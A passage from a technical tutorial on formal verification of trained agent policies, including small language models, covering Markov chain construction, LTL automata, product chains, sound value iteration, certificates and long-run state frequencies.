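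Relying on past doses does no harm within the model, because they are correlated with the patient's condition in the records. The policy could fail in a hospital with different dosing practices. The survival probability doesn't reveal this risk. The shuffling test doesn't prove that the policy would fail elsewhere, but it identifies what to test on new data.

### Platelet orders

Blood platelets keep for about five days, so a blood bank throws some away if it orders too many and may run out if it orders too few. Gross modelled a regional blood bank in the Netherlands as an MDP whose state consists of the day of the week, the pending order and the stock of platelets of each age. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the Markov chain built from the trained policy has only 5,209.

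The policy runs out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days) with probability 2.9%, compared with about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ for the best possible policy. This comparison is somewhat harsh because the query counts only stockouts, while training also penalised expired platelets. Still, the gap is wide enough that a blood bank would want to know about it before using the policy.

An until formula gives a 1.5% probability that stock stays at five units or more until it hits zero. About half of all stockouts therefore come without a period of low stock that could warn the staff.

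### Language models as policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied the construction to five small open language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. An encoder turns each state into a prompt that describes the task and asks for one action, the model answers, and a parser extracts the action from the answer. The verified policy consists of all three parts, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs its own check. Gross et al. fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always got the same answer.

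In the Frozen Lake task, an agent must cross a slippery grid of sixteen cells without falling into a hole. In the taxi task, it must not run out of fuel, and in the stock market task, it must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure for each language model and for a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Frozen Lake | Taxi | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result in 5 hours |
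| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading. Mistral's chain has only four states, and any route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven cells, so the agent never reaches the goal. Always answering "up" would produce exactly these four states and ten transitions, with the agent sliding back and forth along the top row. A second query for the probability of reaching the goal would have returned 0.

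The ranking of the models is out of date, and even the smallest differences between models depended on one prompt per task. A year later, in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, two much stronger models produced policies with the best possible success probability in all 18 runs, on Frozen Lake and on versions of the other two tasks. These models wrote the weights of a small network instead of choosing each action themselves, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

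Gross and colleagues and the bridge study checked only reachability, the probability of ever entering a bad state. The sepsis, platelet and weight-writing studies also checked until formulas. None of these studies checked a formula such as G F tool or a long-run frequency, although the same kind of chain would support both.

### State explosion

Each variable added to the model multiplies the number of states. In the platelet model, the variables have about 12 billion possible combinations of values, and only the limit on total stock and the ordering rules keep the number of reachable states under two million. Counting units more finely or allowing a longer shelf life would quickly push the number above that.

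State explosion is easy to notice because the program runs out of memory or time. When the policy is a language model, time usually runs out first. Building a 17-state chain for Frozen Lake took more than four hours with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

Merging states that behave identically helps with the later calculation. Volk and colleagues shrank their model of a children's board game by 95% this way without changing any result. But the program must usually build the large model before merging states, so this saves little when construction is the bottleneck.

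### Substituted actions

If a policy chooses an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order. The parser for language models can fall back on a default when it cannot read the model's answer. In both cases, the chain records the substitute as if the policy had chosen it.

DeepSeek-R1's perfect score in the taxi task may be partly due to this fallback rule, since the model gave two invalid answers during the construction of a chain with only six states. The result is correct for the model with its fallback, but it is weak evidence of how well the model drives on its own.

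The remedy is to count the substitutions, or to label the states where they occur and compute the probability of reaching one. If this probability is 0, the fallback is irrelevant. Otherwise, the deployed agent needs the same fallback, because an agent that instead stops with an error or repeats its last action produces a different Markov chain.

### A model that differs from the simulator or the world

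Many agents train in a simulator, while the chain uses a separately written model, and the two can differ in details such as what happens at the edge of a grid. Running the policy in the simulator reveals large differences. For example, under "always direct", the model's probability of danger within three steps is 0.206, so about 2,060 of 10,000 simulated runs should include danger by then, give or take 80. A count of 2,300 would mean that the simulator and the model differ.

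This test can't detect an error that the simulator and the model share. Detecting one requires data from the real environment, and some methods, such as ProbGuard (described in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026), learn the chain itself from recorded runs. Policies for quantum computers have a similar problem with hardware noise. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* includes this noise in the transition probabilities, but the result is exact only if the real device has the assumed noise.

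Small errors in a model's probabilities can matter more than the choice of policy. When the probabilities are uncertain, replacing them with intervals shows how much the result depends on them. In the board game of Volk and colleagues, each face of the die has probability 1/6 and the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. If the probability of each face may deviate by up to 1/36, the best achievable probability of winning ranges from 0.43 to 0.80.

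The three-state agent is less sensitive. Suppose the probability of danger on the direct route is between 0.08 and 0.12, and the probability of finding the tool changes so that the sum of the two stays the same. "Always direct" then reaches the tool before danger with probability between 0.80 and 0.87, so it misses the required 0.9 in every case.

### A seed that is fixed only during verification

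Language models normally sample each word at random. Fixing the seed makes the policy deterministic, so the chain contains only one sampled answer for each state. When the agent is used with fresh seeds, it will sometimes answer differently and reach states that are missing from the chain. The effect can be as drastic as in Crazy Climber.

Gross and colleagues fixed the seed because Ollama, the program that ran their models, did not provide the probabilities of the possible answers, which would have let them build the chain of the randomised policy. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* warns that cloud services may return different answers to the same prompt even when the model always picks the most likely word. Repeating the prompt several times in each state exposes such differences.

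A safer option is to deploy the same actions that were verified. The construction produces a list with one action for every state it explores. If it explores every reachable state, the agent can look up its actions in this list instead of calling the language model again.

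## Computing the probability that a temporal formula holds

The agent's Markov chain records where the agent is, but not what has happened so far. If the agent is at home, the formula ¬danger U tool ("no danger before the tool") is satisfied if it found the tool first, violated if it met danger first, and undecided if it has done neither. An automaton keeps track of this by reading the labels of the run one at a time. Pairing its states with those of the chain gives a larger Markov chain, the product chain, in which the probability of the formula is the probability of reaching certain states.

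### From a formula to an automaton

Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, build automata with an operation called "after". It takes a formula and the labels of the current state, and returns the formula that the rest of the run has to satisfy. For the until operator, the rule is

$$\text{after}(\varphi\,U\,\psi,\,a) = \text{after}(\psi,a) \,\vee\, \big(\text{after}(\varphi,a) \wedge \varphi\,U\,\psi\big).$$

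Either $\psi$ holds now, or $\varphi$ holds now and the until formula must still hold from the next position.

Apply this to ¬danger U tool. If the state is the tool, the left half is true and nothing remains to be satisfied. At home, the left half is false and ¬danger is true, which leaves the original formula unchanged. In danger, both halves are false. "True" and "false" never change again, so only three formulas can occur, and each becomes a state of the automaton:

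| State | Remaining formula | On home | On tool | On danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | ¬danger U tool | waiting | succeeded | failed |
| succeeded | true | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| failed | false | failed | failed | failed |

A run satisfies the formula exactly if the automaton reaches "succeeded".

No finite part of a run determines whether G F tool ("tool occurs infinitely often") holds, so acceptance must depend on the whole infinite run. A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting states and accepts a run if the run visits that set infinitely often. For G F tool, two states are enough: an accepting state for "the last label was tool" and a non-accepting state for "the last label was not tool". The until automaton is also a Büchi automaton if "succeeded" is its accepting state, because it stays in that state forever after reaching it.

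### A formula that defeats deterministic Büchi automata

Both automata above are deterministic, which means the current state and the next label determine the next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy F G home ("eventually always home").

Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy F G home. The run labeled home at every step satisfies the formula, so the automaton visits an accepting state at some point while reading it. If we insert one visit to the tool just after that point and then continue with home forever, the new run still satisfies the formula, so the automaton must visit an accepting state again after the tool. We can then insert another visit to the tool after that accepting state, and repeat this forever. Later insertions cannot undo earlier visits to accepting states, because a deterministic automaton's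 state after finitely many labels depends only on those labels. The resulting run contains the tool infinitely often and so violates F G home, yet the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often and accepts it, which contradicts the assumption.

A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label, can represent the formula. It starts in the state "unsettled". Whenever it reads home, it may stay there or move to "settled", which is accepting and has a transition only for home. The automaton accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices visits "settled" infinitely often. In such a sequence, the move to "settled" marks a moment from which the agent stays at home.

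### Why guesses do not mix with probabilities

Pairing this automaton with the chain of "always direct" does not produce a Markov chain, because some rows do not sum to 1. From (home, unsettled), the chain stays at home with probability 0.4, and the automaton may then be in either state, so (home, unsettled) and (home, settled) both receive 0.4. With 0.5 for the tool and 0.1 for danger, the row sums to 1.4. From (home, settled), the only possible step is to stay at home, so that row sums to 0.4. *Markov Chains and Unambiguous Automata* (Baier, Kiefer and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect on a two-state chain.

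Treating each guess as an action in an MDP fixes the row sums but can give the wrong answer. For example, suppose an automaton guesses at the initial state whether the next state will be the tool, rejects if the guess is wrong and accepts everything otherwise. One of the two guesses is right for every run, so the automaton accepts all runs and the correct probability is 1. But under "always direct" the next state is the tool with probability 0.5, so any policy that has to guess in advance is right half the time, and the MDP's best value is 0.5.

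### Rabin and limit-deterministic automata

A deterministic Rabin automaton avoids guesses by using a richer acceptance condition, a list of pairs of state sets $(I_1,F_1),\dots,(I_k,F_k)$. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $I_i$ infinitely often and $F_i$ only finitely often. For F G home, the automaton needs only two states, which record whether the last label was home, and the single pair $I = \{\text{at home}\}$, $F = \{\text{away}\}$. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton.

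A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton is still nondeterministic, but only in an initial part that contains no accepting states. At some step it jumps to a deterministic part and never leaves. The nondeterministic automaton for F G home has this form once we add a rejecting trap state for the missing transitions from "settled". *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a version in which the jump is a separate transition that reads no label, so a policy can choose it like an action.

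Courcoubetis and Yannakakis introduced limit-deterministic automata to decide whether a formula holds with probability 1, according to *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017). Any such automaton can be used to check whether the formula holds with positive probability. If it does, then after some finite beginning of a run, the automaton can jump to its deterministic part and accept the rest of the run with positive probability. Applying the same test to the negated formula shows whether the original holds with probability 1.

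A limit-deterministic automaton does not always give the exact probability. The one that guesses whether the tool comes next gave 0.5 instead of 1. In 2016, Sickert and others published a translation to limit-deterministic automata that do give exact probabilities. It brought limit-deterministic automata back into use after two decades in which most researchers preferred Rabin automata.

Unambiguous automata can also be used with Markov chains. They may guess as long as no run has more than one accepting sequence of guesses, so the probabilities of different guesses can be added without double counting. In the tool-guessing example, each guess is right with probability 0.5, and these probabilities add up to 1, the correct answer. Baier and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for computing probabilities with these automata and found that earlier published algorithms shared a fundamental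 error.

### How large the automata get

For a formula of length $n$, a nondeterministic Büchi automaton needs at most $2^{O(n)}$ states. A deterministic Rabin automaton needs at most $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states and $2^n$ pairs. Limit-deterministic automata have the same doubly exponential bound on states, and some formulas require automata that large.

The construction of Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert shows where the second exponential comes from. It guesses which "eventually" and "until" parts of the formula hold infinitely often and which "always" parts hold from some point on. Simple automata can then check both the guess and the formula. A nondeterministic automaton follows one guess at a time, but a deterministic one has to run the checks for all the guesses in parallel, with one Rabin pair per guess.

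Some requirements force this growth. One example is "the agent eventually meets danger, and it was at the tool exactly ten steps before the first danger". A deterministic automaton has to record which of the last ten steps were at the tool, because the first danger could come ten steps after any of them. Baier and colleagues show that a deterministic automaton for this kind of requirement needs at least $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, while an unambiguous automaton needs 11.

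Common requirements need much smaller automata. G ¬danger, G F tool and F G home each need two states, and ¬danger U tool needs three. A deadline of $k$ steps adds roughly $k$ states for counting.

Users rarely have to build an automaton by hand. Spot, a C++ library, and Owl, a Java library, translate LTL into several kinds of automata, and PRISM turns formulas into deterministic Rabin automata internally. In experiments by Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, a translation through limit-deterministic automata outperformed Spot on several families of formulas, including some from a 2016 competition, and did about as well on random ones. The choice of translator matters mostly for long formulas, since each extra automaton state can add another copy of the agent's chain to the product.

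### The product chain

Let the agent's chain have states $S$, transition probabilities $P$, initial state $s_0$ and labels $L$. Let the deterministic automaton have states $Q$, initial state $q_0$ and transition function $\delta$. The product chain has pairs $(s,q)$ as its states and starts in $(s_0, \delta(q_0, L(s_0)))$. Its transition probabilities are

$$P_\otimes\big((s,q),(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

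The agent moves as before, and the automaton reads the labels of the state the agent has just reached. Each $s'$ has exactly one matching $q'$, so every row sums to 1.

Call a recurrent class of the product accepting if, for at least one Rabin pair, the class contains an automaton state from $I_i$ and none from $F_i$. For a Büchi automaton, the class just has to contain an accepting state. The central result is that

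$$\Pr(\text{the run satisfies } \varphi) = \Pr_\otimes(\text{the product reaches an accepting recurrent class}).$$

The proof uses three facts. First, because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the agent's chain corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and matching finite prefixes have equal probabilities, so $\varphi$ has the same probability in both chains. Second, a run satisfies $\varphi$ if and only if the automaton states it visits infinitely often meet the acceptance condition. Third, the states that a run of a finite chain visits infinitely often form, with probability 1, exactly one recurrent class. Therefore, with probability 1, a run that enters an accepting class satisfies $\varphi$, and a run that enters any other recurrent class violates it.

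We use the transition probabilities here only to compute the probability of reaching each class. Whether a class is accepting depends on which states it contains, even if the chain rarely visits some of them.

### Tool before danger

For "always direct" and ¬danger U tool, the product has seven reachable states:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| (home, waiting) | (home, waiting) 0.4; (tool, succeeded) 0.5; (danger, failed) 0.1 |
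| (home, succeeded) | (home, succeeded) 0.4; (tool, succeeded) 0.5; (danger, succeeded) 0.1 |
| (tool, succeeded) | (home, succeeded) 1 |
| (danger, succeeded) | (home, succeeded) 1 |
| (home, failed) | (home, failed) 0.4; (tool, failed) 0.5; (danger, failed) 0.1 |
| (tool, failed) | (home, failed) 1 |
| (danger, failed) | (home, failed) 1 |

The three "succeeded" pairs form an accepting recurrent class, and the three "failed" pairs form a non-accepting one. The agent's own chain has a single recurrent class, but the product has two because its states also record what came first.

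Only (home, waiting) is transient. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching the accepting class from there. One step leads back to the same pair with probability 0.4, into the accepting class with probability 0.5 and into the other class with probability 0.1, so

$$p = 0.4\,p + 0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0, \qquad p = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

The requirement was at least 0.9, so "always direct" fails.

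Under "always careful", the equation is $p = 0.8p + 0.2$, which gives $p = 1$. The equation isn't necessary here, because the product never reaches a "failed" pair and its only recurrent class is accepting.

For "careful until the first visit to the tool, direct from then on", the mode in the policy's memory determines the automaton's state. The automaton is in "waiting" whenever the mode is "before" and in "succeeded" whenever the mode is "after". The product therefore has four states, as many as the policy's chain, and again $p = 1$.

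We can illustrate the Rabin condition with the policy that goes direct on its first trip, then stays direct if it found the tool and turns careful if it met danger. The formula G F tool ∧ F G ¬danger requires that the agent find the tool infinitely often and meet danger only finitely often. An automaton that remembers the last label can check this formula with the pair $I = \{\text{tool}\}$, $F = \{\text{danger}\}$.

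If the agent finds the tool first, it ends in a class where tool and danger both recur, which the pair rejects. If it meets danger first, it ends in a class with only home and tool, which the pair accepts. The formula therefore holds with probability 1/6, the probability that the agent meets danger first.

### The whole procedure and its cost

1. **Translate the formula** into a deterministic automaton. This takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case.
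2. **Build the reachable part of the product.** It has at most $|S| \cdot |Q|$ states.
3. **Find the recurrent classes** with a linear-time graph search.
4. **Mark the accepting classes** by comparing each class with each Rabin pair.
5. **Settle the easy states.** A state that cannot reach an accepting class has probability 0, and one that cannot reach any other recurrent class has probability 1. Two backward graph searches find all of these.
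6. **Solve linear equations** for the remaining states. Each state $v$ has one unknown and one equation,

$$x_v = \sum_{w} P_\otimes(v,w)\, x_w.$$

Fixing the values from step 5 is essential because it makes the solution unique. Without them, the equations have many solutions, such as 0 everywhere. Standard elimination solves the system in time cubic in the number of unknowns, and usually faster when each state has few successors.

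Steps 3 to 5 use no arithmetic on probabilities, so they involve no rounding. If the only question is whether the formula holds with probability 1, the procedure can stop after step 5.

Once the deterministic automaton is built, the remaining steps take time polynomial in the size of the product. Markov chains do not require the doubly exponential translation, though. *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) describes how a singly exponential translation to unambiguous automata leads to an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory. This is optimal because the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory.

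The problem is harder for MDPs. The procedure replaces recurrent classes with end components, the parts of the MDP in which some policy can stay forever, and computes the highest probability that any policy can achieve. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, but doubly exponential time in the size of the formula is now unavoidable. Adding up the probabilities of different guesses no longer works, because the same policy has to be used for all of them, and a different policy might be best for each.

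### When the iteration stops too early

For large models, programs usually replace elimination with value iteration, which needs little memory beyond the model. It starts with 1 for states in accepting classes and 0 for all other states. Each update replaces every state's value with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. After $k$ updates, the value is the probability of reaching an accepting class within $k$ steps, so it approaches the right answer from below. Programs usually stop when an update changes no value by more than a small threshold, often $10^{-6}$.

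Take a state that stays put with probability $1 - 10^{-6}$ and otherwise moves to an accepting or a rejecting class with equal probability. The exact answer is 0.5, by symmetry or from the equation

$$p = (1 - 10^{-6})\,p + 0.5 \cdot 10^{-6}.$$

Value iteration starts at 0, and the first update gives 0.0000005. The change is below $10^{-6}$, so the program stops and reports a probability of practically zero. Some programs instead measure the change relative to the current value. On this chain, they stop after about 693,000 updates at 0.25, half the right answer.

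A trained agent can produce this kind of chain if it rarely acts. Suppose the agent waits at home and takes the direct route only once in a million steps. The probability that it meets danger before the tool is still 1/6, but value iteration with the simple stopping rule returns 0.0000001. This error always makes the result too low, so the agent looks safer than it is when the formula describes a failure.

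*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports that two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, both returned 0.7248 on a small MDP whose exact answer is 0.75, even though the requested precision was $10^{-6}$. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) states that this threshold has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. It also notes that value iteration is accurate enough on most case studies, which helps explain why so few people noticed the problem. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier.

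### Interval iteration

Interval iteration runs the same updates twice, once from below and once from above. The lower values start at 0 and the upper values at 1, except where the graph searches have already settled the answer. The exact probability always lies between the two, so the gap shows how large the error can be. For "always direct" and ¬danger U tool, the values at (home, waiting) are:

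| Updates | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.8376 |

The program can stop and return the midpoint once the gap is less than twice the permitted error. It can often stop earlier when checking a bound. After two updates, for example, the upper value is 0.86, so "always direct" misses the required 0.9. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) uses the corresponding rule that a state satisfies a bound only if every value in its interval does.

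The graph searches matter for correctness here too. If the "failed" pairs started with an upper value of 1, they would keep it forever, because they lead only to other "failed" pairs. The upper value at (home, waiting) would then also stay at 1.

Interval iteration is safe but can be slow. On the chain that stays in its current state with probability $1 - 10^{-6}$, each update shrinks the gap by one part in a million, so reaching an error of at most $10^{-6}$ takes about 13 million updates. On the small MDP of Quatmann and Katoen, interval iteration took around 300,000 updates. In the worst case, the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of states, even for Markov chains.

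Several newer methods get a reliable upper bound with less work. Quatmann and Katoen compute two quantities for each undecided state $s$: the probability $a_k(s)$ of reaching the target within $k$ steps and the probability $b_k(s)$ of still being undecided after $k$ steps. The answer from the initial state $s_0$ then lies between

$$a_k(s_0) + b_k(s_0)\,\min_s \frac{a_k(s)}{1-b_k(s)} \quad\text{and}\quad a_k(s_0) + b_k(s_0)\,\max_s \frac{a_k(s)}{1-b_k(s)}.$$

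The slow chain has only one undecided state, so the minimum and maximum coincide. With $k = 1$, the ratio is $0.0000005/0.000001 = 0.5$, and both bounds equal 0.5 after one update. Models with many undecided states gain much less. The average speed-up over interval iteration in the paper's experiments was about 20%.

Hartmanns and Kaminski first run ordinary value iteration, then guess an upper bound slightly above the result and test it with further updates. If the updates lower all the guessed values, the guess is a valid upper bound. If the updates raise them, the program resumes value iteration from the lower values with a stricter stopping threshold and tests a new guess later.

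*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) instead guesses the values of a few well-chosen states. On the slow chain, one update raises a guess of 0.4 to 0.4000001, so 0.4 is too low, and lowers a guess of 0.6 to 0.5999999, so 0.6 is too high. Halving the range twenty times this way gives the answer to within one millionth. For Markov chains in general, the method needs fewer than exponentially many updates. The gains in practice are modest. The method was the fastest on 86 of 474 benchmark problems, and there was little or no difference on most of the others.

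### Exact arithmetic

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds every result to about sixteen significant digits, so even a sound method can produce incorrect bounds. A program can keep the bounds valid by rounding lower values down and upper values up, but the bounds may then stop converging before the gap between them is small enough.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing each probability as a fraction of whole numbers. It gives exactly 5/6 for the "always direct" equation. But the numerators and denominators can become very long during the calculation, which slows it down and uses more memory.

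*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of MDPs on which every method that uses ordinary arithmetic fails once the model is large enough. In these models, each step towards either end of a long corridor has a 50% chance of leading back to the start. For a corridor of length 20, the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the good end are 1/3 and 2/3, but simple value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500. Commercial linear-programming solvers, which are exact in theory, also failed on longer corridors. Storm's exact mode returned the right values but took longer.

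For a trained policy, trying exact arithmetic first is often safest, because the program has to solve only one system of linear equations, which is usually fairly small.

### Certificates

Even an exact method can give a wrong answer if its implementation contains a bug. A certificate is a set of numbers, returned with the answer, that a separate and much simpler program can check.

To prove an upper bound on a Markov chain, a certificate assigns a value to every state, with 1 for the target states. The checker updates the values once. If none rises, each is a valid upper bound, because the true probabilities are the smallest solution of the equations. To prove that "always direct" fails its requirement, the certificate can assign 1 to "succeeded" pairs, 0 to "failed" pairs and 0.85 to (home, waiting). Updating (home, waiting) gives $0.4 \cdot 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.84$, which is below 0.85, so the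 true probability is at most 0.85 and cannot reach 0.9.

For a lower bound, the certificate must show that no value falls in an update, and it must also give each state with a positive value a whole number that bounds its distance to the target. The target has distance 0, and every other such state needs a successor whose number is at least one lower. Without these numbers, all "failed" pairs could have the value 1, since no value would fall in an update even though these pairs never reach the target. "Failed" pairs cannot have such numbers, because the numbers would have to decrease forever without reaching 0. For (home, waiting), the value 0.8 with distance 1 meets both conditions, since $0.4 \cdot 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.82 \geq 0.8$ and the tool is one step away.

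In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) added certificates to Storm and wrote an independent checker that they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Two methods, one exact and one based on interval iteration, together solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. Producing a certificate usually made the exact method at most twice as slow and the interval-based method 1.5 to 4 times as slow. The checker typically took a few seconds for models with 100,000 states. Plain interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because rounding made some value slightly too high or too low. The checks also exposed bugs in Storm's new code during development.

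The proof covers the checker's calculation but not the program that turns a PRISM file into a list of states and transitions. For a temporal formula, users must also trust the translation into an automaton and the marking of accepting classes, because a reachability certificate on the product checks neither. The team planned to extend its certificates to ω-regular properties. Later that year, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presented certificates for combinations of such properties. It also compared two kinds of certificate for a single reachability probability. The kind in Storm bounds the probability from every state, while the older Farkas certificates, which come from linear programming, prove one fixed bound for the initial state.

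## Checking how often the agent is in each state in the long run

Whether a recurrent class is accepting depends only on which states it contains. Whether the agent meets the limits on time at the tool and in danger also depends on how it divides its time among those states, so we need the transition probabilities inside the class.

### The steady-state equations

Let $p_t(s)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. The agent can only arrive in $s'$ from the state it was in one step earlier, so

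$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s p_t(s)\,P(s,s').$$

Now average both sides over $T$ steps. The left side averages $p(s')$ over steps 1 to $T$ and the right side uses the averages over steps 0 to $T-1$. Shifting the window by one step changes an average by at most $1/T$, which vanishes as $T$ grows. The long-run frequencies therefore satisfy

$$\pi P = \pi, \qquad \sum_s \pi(s) = 1.$$

A solution $\pi$ is called a steady-state or stationary distribution. For "always direct", the equations are

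$$\begin{aligned}
\pi(\text{home}) &= 0.4\,\pi(\text{home}) + \pi(\text{tool}) + \pi(\text{danger}),\\
\pi(\text{tool}) &= 0.5\,\pi(\text{home}),\\
\pi(\text{danger}) &= 0.1\,\pi(\text{home}).
\end{aligned}$$

Substituting the last two lines into the first gives only $\pi(\text{home}) = \pi(\text{home})$. One balance equation always follows from the others, so we need the condition that the frequencies sum to 1. It gives $1.6\,\pi(\text{home}) = 1$, and hence

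$$\pi(\text{home}) = \tfrac{5}{8}, \qquad \pi(\text{tool}) = \tfrac{5}{16}, \qquad \pi(\text{danger}) = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

The agent spends 31.25% of its time at the tool, which meets the requirement of at least 25%. It spends 6.25% of its time in danger, which exceeds the limit of 5%. Under the "always careful" policy, the agent spends 5/6 of its time at home, 1/6 at the tool and none in danger, so it meets the danger limit but not the tool requirement.

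### Periodic chains

Under "always direct", the probability of being at home starts at 1, is 0.4, 0.76, 0.544 and 0.674 over the next four steps, and eventually settles at 0.625. In some chains these probabilities never settle. If the agent always left home at once, going to the tool with probability 5/6 and to danger with probability 1/6, it would be at home at every even step and away at every odd step. The probability of being at home would then alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

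Such a chain is periodic, but its long-run frequencies still exist because they are averages over time. The steady-state equations give frequencies of 1/2 for home, 5/12 for the tool and 1/12 for danger. In any finite chain, the averages stay between 0 and 1, and any limit point of them satisfies the steady-state equations. If the chain has one recurrent class, the equations have only one solution, so the averages converge to it.

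Periodicity does matter for programs that find $\pi$ by updating the state probabilities step by step, because these can keep alternating without converging. Meggendorfer (2023), in *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions*, describes a standard remedy, which is to let the chain pause in its current state with some fixed probability $\alpha$ at each step. The transition matrix becomes $\alpha I + (1-\alpha)P$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Because $\alpha$ is the same in every state, the long-run frequencies don't change, but the alternation dies out.

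### Several recurrent classes

The equations are no longer sufficient when a chain has several recurrent classes. Take the two-trap chain of Velasquez and colleagues, which enters the traps with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Writing $\pi_0$ for the first state and $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ for the traps, the equations are

$$\pi_0 = 0, \qquad \pi_1 = 0.6\,\pi_0 + \pi_1, \qquad \pi_2 = 0.4\,\pi_0 + \pi_2, \qquad \pi_0 + \pi_1 + \pi_2 = 1.$$

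Any split of the agent's time between the traps solves these equations. For example, 95% in the first trap and 5% in the second is a solution, so a program that used only these equations could accept a requirement that the agent spend at least 90% of its time in the first trap.

The equations leave the split open because they contain no information about where the chain starts. The correct split comes from the probabilities of reaching each class. If $\pi_R$ is the steady-state distribution inside a recurrent class $R$, then every state $s$ in $R$ has the frequency

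$$\pi(s) = \Pr(\text{the chain reaches } R)\cdot \pi_R(s),$$

and transient states have frequency 0. For the two traps, this gives 0.6 and 0.4.

### Averages and single runs

The frequency 0.6 is an average over runs, each of which stays in one trap. A policy can therefore meet constraints on average that no single run could meet. In *Steady-State Policy Synthesis in Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, Atia, Beckus and colleagues describe an agent that starts on a large frozen island and can cross to either of two smaller ones, but can never leave the one it chooses. Their constraints require the agent to spend at least 25% of its time among the logs on each small island. A policy can meet both constraints on average, although every run misses at least one.

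The same can happen with the three-state agent. Suppose it tosses a weighted coin once, before its first step, and then goes direct forever with probability 3/4 or careful forever with probability 1/4. Its average frequencies are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{tool:}\quad & \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{5}{16} + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac16 \approx 27.6\%,\\
\text{danger:}\quad & \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{1}{16} \approx 4.7\%.
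\end{aligned}$$

Both requirements hold on average across runs, but each run violates one of them with probability 1. The direct runs spend too much of their time in danger (6.25%), and the careful runs spend too little at the tool (16.7%). If a company deployed many such agents, the fleet as a whole would meet both limits, but each agent would permanently break one of them.

A bound on the average time spent in a state limits single runs only loosely. If the average time in danger is at most 5%, then at most 10% of runs can spend half their time or more there, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above 5%. If the average time in a state is at least 25%, up to 75% of runs may still never visit it.

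In a unichain, every run has the same long-run frequencies $\pi$ with probability 1. To guarantee that the runs of a multichain also meet the bound with probability 1, we can check the bound separately in each recurrent class that the chain can reach.

Even then, the guarantee applies to the limit, not to any fixed number of steps. In 1,000 steps, "always direct" visits danger about 62 times, give or take 7. In roughly one log in twenty, danger would occur in at most 5% of steps, even though its long-run frequency is 6.25%.

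### Long-run frequencies on the product chain

A temporal formula can turn a unichain into a multichain. The chain of "always direct" has one recurrent class, but its product with the automaton for ¬danger U tool has two, which the product reaches with probabilities 5/6 and 1/6. The agent behaves the same way in both, so each class divides its time among home, tool and danger in the ratio 10 : 5 : 1. Multiplying by the probabilities of reaching the classes gives:

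| | Succeeded | Failed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | 25/48 | 5/48 | 5/8 |
| tool | 25/96 | 5/96 | 5/16 |
| danger | 5/96 | 1/96 | 1/16 |

Adding the long-run frequencies of all product pairs that contain a given state gives that state's frequency in the agent's own chain. For example, the agent is at home exactly when the product is in a pair that contains home, and the product can only be in one pair at a time. The probability of being at home is therefore the sum of those pairs' probabilities at every step, and the same is true of their averages over time. This holds for any policy and any number of recurrent classes.

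Velasquez and colleagues reach the same sums by a different argument, called lumping. They group the pairs in a recurrent class by environment state, so all pairs containing home form one block. The grouping is lumpable if any two pairs in the same block have the same probability of moving to each block. In that case, the sequence of blocks is also a Markov chain, and the frequency of each block is the sum of the frequencies of its pairs.

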